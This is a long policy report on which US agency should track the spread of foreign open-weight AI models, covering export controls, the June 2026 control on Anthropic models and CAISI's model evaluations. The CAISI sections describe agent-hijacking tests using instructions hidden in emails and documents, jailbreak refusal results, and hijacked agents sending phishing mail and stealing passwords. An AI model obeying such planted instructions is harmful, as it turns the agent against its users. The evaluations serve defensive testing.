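*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats every open-weight model, including Llama and Qwen, as automatically published. That reading is safe for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, because its license lets people copy and redistribute it freely. It is less certain for models whose developers make users accept terms before downloading, or limit what large companies may do with the weights. BIS could argue that such terms restrict further dissemination. But an American developer that wanted to avoid BIS could choose a more permissive license.

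### Foreign-availability assessments

An export control accomplishes little if the buyer can get an equally good product elsewhere. ECRA therefore requires Commerce to have a process for assessing whether comparable foreign items are available. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies four statutory criteria: the item must be available in fact to the country concerned, come from a source outside the United States, exist in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, and be of comparable quality.

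An exporter or one of the technical advisory committees to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can start a foreign availability assessment by submitting a claim. The 2003 edition of BIS's rules distinguishes requests to lift a control from requests by a company whose license application BIS has denied. The exporter supplies evidence, which according to BIS includes the estimated demand for the item and the control's effect on the company, such as lost sales. BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments* explains that its Office of Technology Evaluation does the analysis and that a positive finding can lead to a revision of the control. The Defense and State Departments contribute data and recommendations.

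Suppose BIS refused to let an American company send a closed model's weights to a customer abroad, and the company replied that the customer could use GLM-5.2 instead. GLM-5.2 would easily meet three of the criteria, because it is on the internet, its developer is Chinese, and people can copy it without limit. Comparable quality would be harder to establish, because one model may be better at writing code and worse at chemistry. BIS could ask CAISI to compare the two models. CAISI already tests Chinese models and, according to the National Law Review, judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release.

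The foreign-availability assessment is probably the best legal argument for giving BIS the job, since its staff already assess whether other products are available abroad. But each assessment covers one controlled item, usually because an exporter has complained. Nobody has a reason to file a claim about a foreign model that doesn't compete with anything BIS controls. The "sufficient quantity" test also concerns supply, so BIS could apply it without finding out how widely the model is used.

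### The January 2025 rule on model weights

In its final days, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, numbered 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. To find out whether it needed a license, a developer would have gone through these steps:

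1. Add up the computing operations that went into training the model. The entry covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations.
2. Check whether the weights were already public. Published weights needed no license, however much computing had gone into them.
3. Compare the model with the strongest open-weight model. A closed model that was less powerful was exempt too.
4. If no exemption applied, seek a license to send the weights to any other country. Outside a short list of allies, BIS would presume that the answer was no.

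An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in training. At that rate, 30,000 of these chips would take a little over three months to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts that threshold at roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry may at first have covered few finished models, or none.

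The comparison in step 3 would have forced Commerce to track open releases. If an American company's closed model had been better than any open one in March, the company would have needed a license to send the weights abroad. If a Chinese lab had then posted the weights of a better model in May, the company would no longer have needed the license. BIS could not have told the company so without knowing about the Chinese release and how good the model was. Someone would have had to watch for strong open models worldwide and test the best of them. Training-compute totals would not have been enough, because developers often keep them private and, as NTIA had pointed out, a small new model can beat a large old one.

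*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the rule largely symbolic. That may be true of the rule as a restriction, but the exemption in step 3 gave BIS more reason to keep up with open models than any other part of the rule did.

The rule also gave BIS authority over some models from foreign labs. If a lab trained a model at a facility built around American AI chips, the model's weights came under US regulations wherever the facility was. The rule gave cloud companies new duties too. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed certain rentals of computing power would lead to an unauthorized export of covered weights.

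The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave countries chip allocations, measured in computing power, and promised in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to keep a public dashboard of how much of each allocation it had licensed. The last update is from 15 January 2025, the day the rule setting the allocations appeared in the Federal Register. A current version would show a monitor roughly which countries could train or run large models, although it would omit smuggled chips.

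### A rule in force that nobody enforces

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. GAO concluded a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, because Commerce had only begun to rescind it. GAO also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The law firm Pillsbury concludes that companies have no legally valid exemption from complying. A developer that sent covered weights abroad without a license would be breaking the rule, even though BIS has promised not to enforce it.

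In its regulatory plan, Commerce promised a replacement by 30 September 2026 that would formally rescind the old rule, the National Law Review reported in July. Commerce had sent a draft to White House reviewers in February, but it was no longer under review by March. Until a replacement takes effect, Commerce could resume enforcing the controls on weights without a new rule or a public comment period.

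Feith explains that the 2025 rule absorbed earlier restrictions on chip sales to Chinese companies outside China. So when Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia and Singapore could apparently buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. BIS issued guidance against such sales about a year later, on 31 May 2026.

### Three weeks in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Commerce imposed an export control on it and Mythos 5, apparently because of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* also mentions a phone call to the administration from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

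Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for particular exports. BIS had restricted Nvidia's H20 chip the same way in April 2025, and the only public record was Nvidia's securities filing. The June letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

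On 26 June, a second letter made an exception for "certain trusted partners". After Commerce withdrew the controls, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Later that month, Anthropic was still offering Mythos 5 only to approved American institutions.

Lawfare describes the June directive as the first US export control on an AI model. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said on ChinaTalk that the Biden administration had already regulated model exports. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the Biden administration's 2025 rule covered model weights but Commerce abandoned it before anyone had to comply.

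The episode supports the case for BIS in one respect, because the agency needed only a day to act on a warning. It also showed how BIS might learn who uses closed models abroad. Anthropic lacked the nationality data that the letter made necessary, and a lasting license requirement would have given the company a strong reason to collect them.

Foreign customers may not wait for such a system, however. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and promoted it as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware. The letter suited Z.ai's marketing well, but the timing doesn't show that it caused the release, which Z.ai must have prepared beforehand. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. If he is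 right, a control on closed models could move foreign users from servers that keep logs to private machines that BIS can't see.

### Whether hosted access is an export

When someone in Paris uses a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only text crosses the border. Lawyers disagree about whether this is an export. If it isn't, BIS can't use licenses to find out who the foreign users are.

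The argument against calling it an export is that the user never receives the controlled item. Commerce acknowledged in 2023 that its semiconductor rules did not cover customers who used chips through a cloud service, according to *Throwing Away the Toaster*. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that people rent remotely. The bill covers chips, not models, but its sponsors evidently think current law has a gap when someone uses a controlled item remotely.

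However, ECRA covers some activities of Americans, as well as items. The National Law Review reports that the June letter relied partly on controls meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence. Letting a foreign spy agency use a powerful hacking tool could plausibly fall under such controls even if no file changed hands. A ban on every foreigner, including a French student in Boston, is much harder to justify this way.

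A model's answer could itself also be an export. If it explains how to make a controlled item, it may count as controlled technology whether a person or a model wrote it. Just Security calls this question largely unaddressed. To control answers, BIS would need developers to log and review what their models write for foreign customers, which is far more than checking who has an account.

Commerce never published its reasoning in the Federal Register. If Congress wanted BIS to monitor paid access, it would be wise to make BIS's authority to do so clear in law, since a company that doubts that authority has good reason to hand over as little as possible.

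### Controls that still work after publication

Khawam argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still reduce the risks if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is something that users still need and can get from only a few suppliers.

Advanced chips are the clearest example, since serving a very large open-weight model to millions of people takes a data center. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. A foreign company that can't get American chips therefore has few alternatives for running today's open models at scale or training the next ones. Chip controls do almost nothing to limit the use of small models that run on a laptop.

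Rented computing power is another possible chokepoint, though an imperfect one. Chinese companies can use chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or Virginia without importing them. Feith notes that the Biden administration restricted this practice in its last days and that the Trump administration dropped the restriction without replacing it.

The government can also act against a developer through BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive some or all American items. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", Lawfare reported. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy chips for its next model but wouldn't affect copies of its earlier ones.

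Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China exploits the lack of US legal tools for regulating published weights. This is consistent with Khawam's argument, because all of these measures regulate something other than the published file. They would also give BIS limited information. BIS could infer from a chip sale to a Malaysian data center that someone there could run a large model, but not which model or for whom.

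### The encryption precedent

BIS already requires some software publishers to notify it. In the 1990s, the government required licenses to export strong encryption, including source code that programmers wanted to post online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this violated the First Amendment, though the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges. In January 2000, BIS, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, stopped requiring a license for freely available encryption source code and instead required publishers to send the agency the code's internet address or a copy by the time of export.

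Publishers had to notify the agency only of the initial export, and people who later used the code did not have to notify anyone. EPIC's *Revised U.S. Encryption Export Control*, a copy of the new rules, shows that publishers also did not have to screen downloads. Posting the code online would not establish that a publisher knew of a prohibited export, even if someone in an embargoed country downloaded it.

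The current requirement is narrower. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that publishers of source code may have to email both the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the National Security Agency if the code contains non-standard cryptography. Older BIS guidance explains that once publishers send the notice, the source code is no longer subject to the export regulations.

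A similar notice for model weights could be just as short. The developer would send the download address, a digital fingerprint of the file, the name of any model it had built on and the amount of computing power it had used. BIS would then have a list of American releases and the models they were built on, whereas Hugging Face relies on whatever uploaders choose to state.

But current rules give developers no reason to send such a notice. Encryption code stays subject to the export regulations until the publisher gives notice, while published weights are already outside them. BIS would first have to amend its regulations to treat the weights of large models the same way as encryption code. It might then face a First Amendment challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech at all. Programmers read source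 code and learn from it, but nobody reads billions of weights, so a court might give weights less protection. Either way, an email on the day of release would burden a developer far less than a license requirement.

The notice would also come too late to serve as a warning, because under the encryption rules it is due only by the time of export. Testers have to run a model to find out what it can do, whereas an expert can start reading source code at once. If BIS asked for the weights a month early, the notice would become a compulsory pre-release review, and developers would object much more strongly.

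The precedent is weakest for foreign models. Z.ai has no reason to email BIS when it posts new weights in Beijing. The 2025 rule's provision on American chips might give BIS a legal claim over some Chinese models, but BIS would have no practical way to enforce it. A notice system would mostly record American releases, which are already the easiest to find. Its main benefit would be the details that developers now leave out about how a model was trained and which models it was built from.

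### Foreign releases and foreign users

Defenders of BIS can argue that a monitor needs information more than it needs the power to stop a release. BIS has records of the chips and equipment that foreign labs buy legally, which help show what those labs could build next. It can't control when foreign labs publish, and the strongest open-weight models now come from China, but no other US agency controls the releases of Chinese labs such as Z.ai either.

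BIS's expertise could also become more relevant if China restricts its own exports. According to Cheung and Wang, Beijing is moving toward a system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, discusses a surprise Chinese proposal for new export controls in October 2026, though she does not think Beijing is stopping the flow of models abroad now. If the best Chinese models became closed, they would spread through contracts and paid accounts, the kind of transactions BIS staff are used to investigating.

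For now, though, Chinese open-weight models spread without any transaction, and BIS has no duty to measure their adoption. It might know that an Indonesian data center bought 5,000 American chips but not that half of them were running Qwen for local banks. If the banks used older chips that needed no license, BIS might have no record of them.

BIS could fill part of this gap by requiring chip buyers to report more. The H200 rule shows that it can attach conditions about model weights to a chip export. It could add a condition that large data centers abroad report which open-weight models they host and which industries their customers work in. Few buyers could avoid this requirement by switching to Huawei while its output is so small. But the requirement would apply only to buyers who needed a license, and BIS would have to check their answers. BIS can also make American companies answer surveys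 under the Defense Production Act, though these would help it track adoption at home more than abroad.

### Staff and money

Checking those answers would require staff. Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal 2025 and increased its funding for 2026. The 2025 amount is about 19 times CAISI's $10 million, but it has to pay for licensing and enforcement across every industry that exports sensitive goods. In recent years BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers abroad. They can inspect a warehouse to see whether a server is there, but working out which models the server runs requires a different skill.

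The government's knowledge of chips is poor, even though they are the part of AI that BIS should know best. Feith cites independent estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips to China through 2025. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

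Feith wants Congress to examine whether BIS has enough staff, technical expertise, intelligence support and enforcement capacity. He sees its problems as a reason to strengthen it and supports several bills that would help. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to build in technical measures for detecting diversion, so BIS would depend less on inspectors. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a framework for identifying foreign actors that copy closed American models through distillation. BIS's defenders can add that Congress could staff BIS with analysts faster than it could build up another agency's legal powers.

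More staff would not fix everything Feith describes. He expects additions to the Entity List in 2026 to be the lowest in a decade. After Beijing threatened retaliation, the administration also shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. BIS had already written the rule, so it was not shelved for lack of analysts. If BIS became the monitor, its findings on Chinese models could also affect negotiations with Beijing, and officials might be tempted to delay or soften those findings.

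## The case for the Commerce Department's AI testing center

BIS can act on a warning within a day, but it relies on others to find out what a newly published model can do. CAISI's staff can download a Chinese release and test it themselves the day it appears, without a subpoena or the developer's consent. Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published five reports on Chinese models. Its existing assignment also covers the adoption of foreign AI systems, so a president who wanted it to monitor diffusion would mostly be asking it to complete work it has already been assigned.

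CAISI can work quickly. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that the center tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders were indecisive.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers under its own control. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's reported results to check that a faulty setup wasn't lowering the scores. Because CAISI controlled the servers, it didn't have to show Z.ai its private test questions.

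Computing power for testing is fairly cheap. CAISI used Nvidia's H200 chips and two newer types. If eight such chips rent for $4 an hour each, three weeks of continuous testing costs about $16,000. Ten sets of eight would still cost less than 2 percent of CAISI's annual budget. People who can design good tests are probably harder to find.

CAISI runs the same tests on American reference models so that it can compare scores. It reaches the closed models through cloud services, and to test their maximum ability it uses versions with the outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't get. CAISI can test GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help, but it needs help from Anthropic and OpenAI to learn how far GLM-5.2 is from the best closed models.

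Many of the tests are public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Developers can train on these or advertise only their best results, so CAISI adds private tests such as PortBench. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden checks test the result. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored about 42 percent on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent.

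Private test questions eventually leak. CAISI sends its questions to American models on outside servers but runs Chinese models on its own servers, so a leak would be more likely to benefit American developers. CAISI would need to replace the questions regularly to keep the comparison fair.

### Turning scores into one number

To combine its benchmarks, CAISI borrows item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The method assumes that the chance of success is

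1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from a table of results for 35 models. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI also uses these scores, along with further assumptions, to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones. It estimates that V4 Pro is about eight months behind.

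A single overall score can hide how much a model's ability varies by task. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on a set of competition mathematics problems, 97 percent to 92, but trailed it on hacking challenges, 32 percent to 46. The hacking scores are more relevant to an official worried about cyberattacks, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's from only part of the test. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate curve for cyber ability, which is more useful for warning than a single overall score.

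### Agents and safeguards

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as email or a web browser. To test whether outsiders can take control of one, CAISI puts it in a simulated office and hides malicious instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document. CAISI tries 31 publicly known attacks, then uses an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to the model. None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also resisted the tailored attacks longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models.

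Safeguard tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. CAISI's private cyber set has 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, which it tries with and without public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on a browser component and left out the malicious wording, so a user with bad intentions could apparently get substantial help by not stating them. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

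People who self-host a model can also strip out its refusals, so CAISI treats these results as the minimum help a misuser could get. Some of the comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because the American models in the safeguard tests were all closed and had their developers' extra filters running. GLM-5.2 had no extra filters, because someone who downloads it doesn't get any. CAISI was measuring what real users would face, but part of the difference comes from releasing weights openly rather than from the developer's nationality. Including an American open-weight model in the same tests would have helped separate the two effects.

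Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that agent tests that check only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. For example, an agent may book the right flight after doing something it should never have done. Several of CAISI's ability tests score only the end product, which is reasonable for judging what an attacker could achieve but less useful for judging whether a bank could safely use the model.

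### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

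The security results were worse for DeepSeek. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

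NIST's claim that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" rests on a comparison with only one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. That model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. Seven months later, CAISI compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini and got roughly the opposite result. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model close enough in price and ability to qualify. CAISI also averaged costs only over tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failed attempts.

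The evaluation also covered adoption. Downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, though from a low starting point, because DeepSeek released R1 only that month.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". His enthusiasm doesn't change the test scores, but a foreign government could reasonably ask whether his department would have published the results as quickly if Chinese models had scored higher.

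### Four more evaluations

In its next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used a better measure of downloads, comparing models at the same age. It found that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10 percent as many downloads as R1 had at that point, and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss. That implies gpt-oss had at least about twice as many first-month downloads as R1, the release that had set off the alarm about Chinese models. The evaluation also found Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

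The May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro shows why a government might want its own tests. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 Pro did well. But its chart comparing the two sets of results includes only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. Readers who saw only a headline such as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* would have missed that V4 Pro was close to the leaders on several public science and mathematics tests.

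CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, which it counts as 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and published the results on 17 July. It was faster with Kimi K3, which it tested with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July, giving cyber defenders a few days' notice before anyone could download the model.

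*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a simulated attack on a small corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the results don't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run bank.

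The speed had drawbacks. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench. GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark also changed between the two July reports. CAISI first reported 21.4 percent, with a standard error of 0.9, but the score in the Kimi K3 results was 24.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The three-point difference doesn't change the ranking, but it is larger than the stated error would suggest, and it would have moved GLM-5.2 from below to above a threshold set at 23 percent.

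| Model | Published | Abilities | Safeguards or hijacking | Censorship | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only | Briefly | No | No |

The last column matters most for monitoring. CAISI published download figures in 2025 but not in any of its three 2026 reports, although Chinese models were spreading faster by then and the White House plan still assigned the subject to CAISI.

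### Khanna's letter and the missing director

The censorship results disappeared at the same time. In 2025, CAISI had asked models politically sensitive questions and counted how often their answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points. DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. On a different set of questions, Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. These results do not fully support Just Security's claim that this alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model, since CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in languages other than Chinese.

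On 13 August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about the missing results and CAISI's leadership. Khanna (2026) noted that the White House plan directs CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship. However, the plan calls for publishing the findings only "as appropriate", which gives the department considerable discretion. Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

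Khanna wanted answers by 1 September. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the questions from Congress but mentioned no answer.

CAISI had lost two directors by the time Khanna wrote his letter. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls Fall's departure a resignation. Khanna's letter also calls it a resignation, but one of its questions cites reports that the White House had ousted both men. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting director of CAISI.

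How much CAISI may publish is also unclear. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of leading models. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments came out the next month, so any such order either had exceptions or didn't last. CAISI still issues guidance despite the halt in research publications that AP reported in November. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A monitor would have to publish findings about particular models as well as advice on how to test them.

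The White House has also taken more control. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both to help manage CAISI six months earlier. Cairncross has since lost his job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Some critics told AP that findings might now be softened to suit the tech industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

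### Legal basis, money and agreements

CAISI's position is insecure partly because Congress never wrote the center's duties into law. The Commerce Department and the White House set its tasks and can change them without a vote in Congress. NIST has statutory authority to issue testing guidelines but can't make them binding.

Two bills in 2024 would have given the center, or one much like it, its own statute. The Future of AI Innovation Act cleared a Senate committee and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act cleared a House committee, but both died when that Congress ended. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, when Democrats are due to take control, and any bill still pending then will have to start again. The wording of a new bill would matter more for monitoring than the center's name. Congress could, for example, require a yearly count of foreign adoption and set a deadline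 for publishing each evaluation.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to AP. Just Security estimates that $60 million would pay for a robust operation with regular evaluations of Chinese models. That is six times the current amount but less than a third of what BIS received in fiscal 2025. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

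For closed models, CAISI relies on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release, including in classified settings. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards.

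CAISI also has partners for its other work. In March 2026, it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, evaluate models before agencies use them, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Scale AI built the DualChem chemistry test under a February 2025 research agreement. FedScoop reports that the government chose the subject, and Scale says it could build similar tests in other fields. CAISI can therefore do more than its budget alone would allow, as long as companies consider the work worthwhile.

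### What CAISI would still miss

Test scores won't show whether a hospital in Manila uses GLM-5.2. Supporters can answer that CAISI counted downloads in 2025 and could do so again with a clear instruction and a few more analysts. Testing also makes the counting more manageable by identifying which of the thousands of open models, perhaps a few dozen, are capable enough to matter.

NIST could improve the data over time through standards. Just Security cites NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information, which began as voluntary advice and is now a condition of defense contracts. A standard for naming the AI models inside products could also start as voluntary and later become a contract requirement. It might eventually reach foreign firms that sell to the US government, but it would probably never affect a Philippine hospital with a local supplier.

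CAISI depends on voluntary cooperation, which is a smaller problem for open-weight models than for closed ones. American companies have cooperated so far, and supporters can argue that under a legal mandate companies might hand over only what the law required. But a company can end its agreement just when its results look bad. CAISI has even less leverage over Chinese labs. If Beijing told them to keep their best models closed, CAISI would have to test those models through paid accounts, if it could get any. The developer would see the test questions and might refuse service or supply a different version of the model. CAISI's main advantage over the other candidates therefore depends on Chinese labs continuing to publish their weights.

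CAISI has no intelligence collectors abroad either, and it could not have learned from a download site that Moonshot was training Kimi K3, or on whose chips. Its supporters don't need to claim otherwise, because experts from other agencies already take part in its evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, and intelligence officers could pass on what they know about models still in training. CAISI would then have to protect secret sources while publishing much of its work, and it would rely on agencies that have no obligation to answer its questions.

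## The case for the intelligence agencies

CAISI published its findings on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched the model. An intelligence agency might have learned about the model while Moonshot was still training it, from intercepted messages, a source on the staff or satellite pictures of a data center. These agencies are already responsible for tracking foreign technology, and they have tracked missiles, aircraft and telephone networks for decades.

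Advance warning is especially valuable with open-weight models because anyone can download one within minutes of its release, whereas a new missile may take years to go from its first test to deployment. If officials learned in May that a Chinese lab planned to publish a model with strong hacking abilities in July, they could spend two months getting banks and utilities to fix their software. But a source inside the lab could report the release date and the size of the training run more reliably than the model's abilities, because the lab itself discovers many of them only by testing the finished model.

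The agencies can also look for military use of AI models after release. Public documents describe some of this use. *Red Lines*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), cites a study of DeepSeek's use in Chinese military and police systems. The table of contents of the two House committees' November report lists a public annex on Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists a classified annex, so the government evidently has relevant information it won't publish.

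The intelligence agencies already write for every department that might respond, and unlike BIS, they don't license exports or run trade policy. Treasury could use a report on a Chinese lab to consider sanctions, and the State Department could use the same report to brief allies. The intelligence agencies also have far more money than any other candidate. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2027, about 8,000 times CAISI's budget, though that money has to cover many subjects besides AI.

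### Which agency does what

ODNI sets priorities for the 18 agencies and brings their findings together, but it collects little intelligence itself. Its director also heads the Super Intelligence Force. The CIA recruits human sources abroad and analyzes information of every kind. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its AI Security Center, set up in 2023, helps defend AI systems against theft and attack, a different job from tracking who uses them.

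President Trump gave the agencies a broad AI task in June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The director of national intelligence must prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, from chips and cloud services to finished products, along with foreign "AI applications and uses" and AI policies. The nonbinding 2025 White House plan had mentioned only foreign frontier projects.

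This is the closest any public instruction to an agency comes to covering a Brazilian ministry's use of Qwen. But it concerns foreign AI that threatens American national security, economic security or competitiveness, and the agencies would have to decide whether the ministry's chatbot does. One analyst might see growing dependence on China, while another might think the chatbot isn't worth collecting intelligence on. The instruction also has no deadline and requires no report, whereas four of the five other orders in the same section of the memorandum have deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

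Trump addressed the memorandum to the CIA's director, among others, but the public text contains no separate AI task for the CIA. It does call for a classified annex within 90 days, which could specify some of what the public text leaves open.

### What Congress has asked for

The agencies can study foreign AI without a law that mentions it, because their general authority covers foreign intelligence on any subject. Congress can still tell them what to produce, usually through the yearly intelligence authorization act. Some of the act's AI provisions protect the government's own computers. The 2026 act, for example, requires agencies to remove certain applications from national security systems. The Senate's bill for 2027 would extend this requirement to all products from companies on several federal lists, including BIS's Entity List, where Z.ai already appears.

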